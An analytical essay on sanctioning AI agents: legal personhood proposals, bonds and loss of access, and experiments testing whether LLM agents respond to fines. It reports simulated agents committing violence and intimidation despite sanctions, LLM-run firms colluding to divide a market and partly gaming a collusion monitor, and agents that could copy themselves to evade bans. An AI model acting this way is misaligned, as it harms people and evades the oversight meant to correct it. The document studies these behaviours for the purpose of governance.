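In February 2017, before today's AI agents existed, the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied later that year in *Of, For, and By the People*. They accepted that the law could make a machine a legal person, as it does with companies, but warned that people could use such a machine to shield themselves from liability. They cited the International Tin Council as a precedent, an intergovernmental organisation that ran out of money in 1985. English courts held that its member states did not have to pay its debts.

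An A-corp could be judgment-proof by design in the same way. Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into one, and its agents cause $2 million of harm. If the owner has limited liability, as Arbel and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the victims get at most $10,000.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would remain liable for their own wrongdoing, such as instructing an agent to commit fraud, and that courts can already make owners pay if a company has too little capital. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. But a victim who asks a court to make the owners pay faces a slow and uncertain lawsuit. It would be safer to require the A-corp to have enough capital or insurance before it starts work.

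Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered criminal punishment in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focused mainly on cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human behaved badly enough to be guilty. Convicting the system could express condemnation on behalf of the victims and could make developers and owners more careful, because they would lose a valuable system.

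One objection is that a machine without a mind can't be guilty. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law already convicts companies, which also have no minds of their own, and that some offences don't require a guilty state of mind. They still conclude that punishing AI is probably not worth the disruption to criminal law, because modest changes to human liability could achieve most of the benefits. One option is to name a person in advance who will be responsible for the system. Britain can require driverless-car companies to do this for safety information.

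Abbott and Sarch are convincing about blame, since nobody gains much from a guilty verdict against a program. Their conclusion is less convincing as a reply to Arbel and colleagues, who want the agent to be liable so that it takes precautions its owner could not. Whether liability would make the agent take those precautions is a factual question.

### Bonds and loss of access

Two sanctions would not require a new kind of legal person. The first is a bond, money that somebody deposits before the agent starts work and loses if the agent is proven to have committed a breach. Because an outside party holds the money, the agent can't spend it or move it to a copy of itself before the penalty is collected.

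Suppose a purchasing agent could save $2,000 by breaking into a supplier's price database, with a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The agent's expected loss exceeds its gain only if the bond is above $20,000. At 5 per cent interest, holding that sum as a bond costs $1,000 a year. A business with 100 agents would need to deposit $2 million, or use one bond for all of them and accept that several breaches might have to be covered by the same money.

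If the owner deposits the bond, the threat of losing it deters the owner as other financial penalties do. The threat deters the agent only if losing the bond would leave the agent less money for its task, or if its instructions make keeping the bond part of the task.

The second sanction is loss of access. A bank can cancel an agent's payment token, a website can block its account, and a cloud company can stop selling it computing power. Arbel and colleagues count permissions among the resources an agent needs, so the threat of losing them could deter it. Loss of access also works on an agent that ignores threats, just as a freeway ban works on robotaxis.

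An owner can evade a ban by starting the same agent again under a new name. A ban therefore has to apply to the registered owner or to every agent the owner runs, which could punish agents that did nothing wrong. An agent could also copy itself to another computer. Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy without money for computing power is harmless, like DNA in a test tube. That is true only if the copy can't steal computing power or find a seller who doesn't check who is buying.

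### An agent that went on offending

Language-model agents do not always respond to sanctions as the A-corp proposal assumes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. All ten ran on the same version of xAI's language model Grok (grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning). The researchers chose Grok because it had produced the most violent town in an earlier simulation. Each agent also had a written profile. The profile for one agent, Anchor, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned "physical confrontations".

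Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one condition, the chance that a report was proven matched the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over such crimes, such as 30 per cent for a punch. In the other, the system kept a signed record of every action, so any report of a real crime could be proven.

In the first test, agents committed 191 crimes in total in the five runs without sanctions, 267 in the runs with sanctions and ordinary proof, and 260 in the runs with sanctions and the signed record. This barely tested deterrence, because agents had to go to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16 per cent of crimes in one of the conditions with sanctions and 4 per cent in the other.

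The researchers then let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The agents proved 42 per cent of reports with ordinary proof and 92 per cent with the signed record. Over five runs in each condition, agents committed 154 crimes with ordinary proof and 118 with the signed record.

Anchor committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, which is one turn. Anchor averaged a crime about every two hours, so there is no sign that sanctions slowed it down. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as further conflict, not as a penalty. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

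Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the drop from 154 to 118 crimes to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But their totals imply that Anchor's crimes fell by slightly more in absolute terms, from 126 to 107. Neither drop is strong evidence, because runs with identical rules differed so much. For example, the five runs with the signed record had between 5 and 43 crimes each.

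The study is also limited because it tested only one model, for two or three simulated days. Deterrence failed largely with one character, who was written as a troublemaker. Most of the crimes were intimidation, the mildest kind. The agents with the signed record were also told that a reported crime "is always proven", so the experiment can't separate the effect of better proof from the effect of telling agents about it.

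The researchers also have a stake in the outcome. Two of them designed CoordX, the protocol that keeps the signed record, and all three designed its system of rules, which can block actions in advance. They benefit if signed records do better than witnesses, and if punishment looks inadequate without blocking. They registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published the code and data, which makes selective reporting harder, but they still shaped the study's design.

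### Fines that cut into profits

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The more they made in total, the lower the price. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not let the two communicate.

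Firms in such a market can make more money by dividing it. Suppose each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If they compete in both products, each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, each earns $1,800. The extra $356 comes from customers, who pay $70 a unit instead of about $63.

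The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. The third set of rules added enforcement:

1. After each round, a program with fixed thresholds checked the public figures for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product.
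2. A suspicious firm first received a warning, which cost nothing.
3. If the pattern continued, the firm paid a fine of 35 per cent of the round's profit, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200.
4. As a last resort, the firm had to stop production for a fixed period, for example five rounds.
5. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour for two rounds could earn a credit that reduced its fines.

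The prompt for every round included each firm's status, any penalties and advice on how to recover. The enforcement program never changed a firm's production decisions, except that a suspended firm made nothing.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written prohibition and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing against themselves and each other. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition reduced collusion when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

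Over the 90 runs with enforcement, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement action. The agents therefore often broke the rule first and changed after a warning or a fine, rather than simply obeying a more strongly worded rule.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the enforcement program monitored the same two things. A firm could therefore lower its score by making a little more of its second product, without competing as hard as it could. Profits were 16 per cent lower than in the runs without rules, but some of that drop came from fines, so it does not measure how much customers gained.

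The researchers also used pilot runs to choose the details of the penalties, dropping versions that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the rules and collected new data, so the result is not an artefact of that selection. But the sanctions were carefully tuned and tested in a small market with complete public data, and a first attempt elsewhere might do worse.

### Punishment in public-goods games

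Economists often study punishment with a public-goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests language models on a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group gains 0.6. In some games, players can then pay one token to take three away from another player.

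When people play, contributions tend to decline over the rounds unless punishment is available. In the human data that Teo uses, punishment raises the average contribution in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, and punishment instead lowered the final contribution at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, higher contributors clearly received more punishment, which would give a responsive agent a reason to contribute less. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, as people usually do, but its contributions still fell slightly. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

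Teo warns that who got punished varied a lot with model size and wording. The program that read the models' answers also recorded unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how models use punishment by having seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. People in a similar experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, but all the models used fewer punishments than rewards. GPT-4o chose the group that allowed punishment 98 per cent of the time but never punished anyone.

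Some models hardly needed punishment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the people did, with only 0.06 punishments per reward. But o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, contributed 5.4 tokens and chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. An optional sanction does little if the players who most need it can avoid it. These figures are more about how models punish than how they react to punishment, so they support Teo's result only indirectly.

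### Did the sanction touch the goal?

A fine might change an agent's behaviour only if it takes something the agent has instructions to pursue. The three experiments that measured a response to sanctions fit this idea, but they also differed in other ways:

| Experiment | Stated aim | What the sanction took | How breaches came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Long-run profit | Profit | Automatic check every round |
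| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Conflict, for the main offender | Influence, a score that set pay | Reports by other agents |
| Teo | None in the main punishment test | Tokens | Every player saw all contributions |

In the market, a fine set a firm back on the only goal in its prompt. In the town, a sanction took away some of Anchor's Influence, but the goal in its profile was conflict, and a report gave it a new opponent. Teo's main punishment test described the payoffs but didn't instruct the models to earn as much as they could, so losing tokens didn't set them back on any goal they had been given.

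A further test in the town supports this explanation. In versions where Influence had no effect, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. If gaining Influence did not attract the agents to crime, losing it would probably not deter them.

The size of the expected penalty could also explain the difference. In the town, an offender gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected loss at about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with ordinary proof. Both are below the 80 points gained, so even an offender who cared only about Influence would have carried on. In the market example, a firm that gained $356 by colluding in a round would be fined between $630 and $1,800, the higher figure being about five rounds' gains. Firms didn't pay a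 fine every round, though, so it is unclear whether collusion became unprofitable on average.

The market agents also received much better instructions. Their notices included advice to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the rounds left until they would qualify for relief. The written prohibition also mentioned market division, but it gave the firms no feedback on their own behaviour. Perhaps the repeated, specific advice would have worked without any fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test this, which is the most important gap in their experiment.

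Differences between the models explain less of the results than one might expect, since one Grok model ignored sanctions in the town but another responded well to them in the market. The models' ability may matter more in the public-goods games. The Qwen models rarely cut their contributions even when the prompt announced the final round, so they do not seem to have planned around the end of the game. Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models stopped cooperating at the end. Agents that look further ahead might also respond more to the threat of a fine, and both Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026.

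Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review had mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. In a simulated marketplace that Ng and Shen described in 2026, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions.

The explanation based on goals is still the most plausible one for Anchor, and it creates a problem for the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues assume that every agent needs resources, so losing them will always matter to it. But Anchor could keep picking fights after losing Influence. A fine would have restrained it only if it had been large enough to stop it from acting at all, which would amount to loss of access.

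Fines would also deter an agent less if its owner told it to finish a job whatever it costs. Whoever wrote Anchor's profile could probably have prevented most of the town's crime by deleting a sentence, more easily than any court could have with fines. Direct sanctions on agents are therefore a poor substitute for holding the people who instruct them liable, although they might help where an agent does something its instructions gave no reason to expect.

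A better experiment would vary one thing at a time in the same town. Anchor could keep its present profile in some runs and be told to earn as much Influence as possible in others. Each version would face either a penalty too small to make crime unprofitable or one large enough to do so, with and without advice on how to comply. If the penalty worked only when it was large and Anchor was pursuing Influence, that would support the idea that a sanction has to affect what the agent is pursuing. If advice alone worked just as well, the fines in the market may have been unnecessary.
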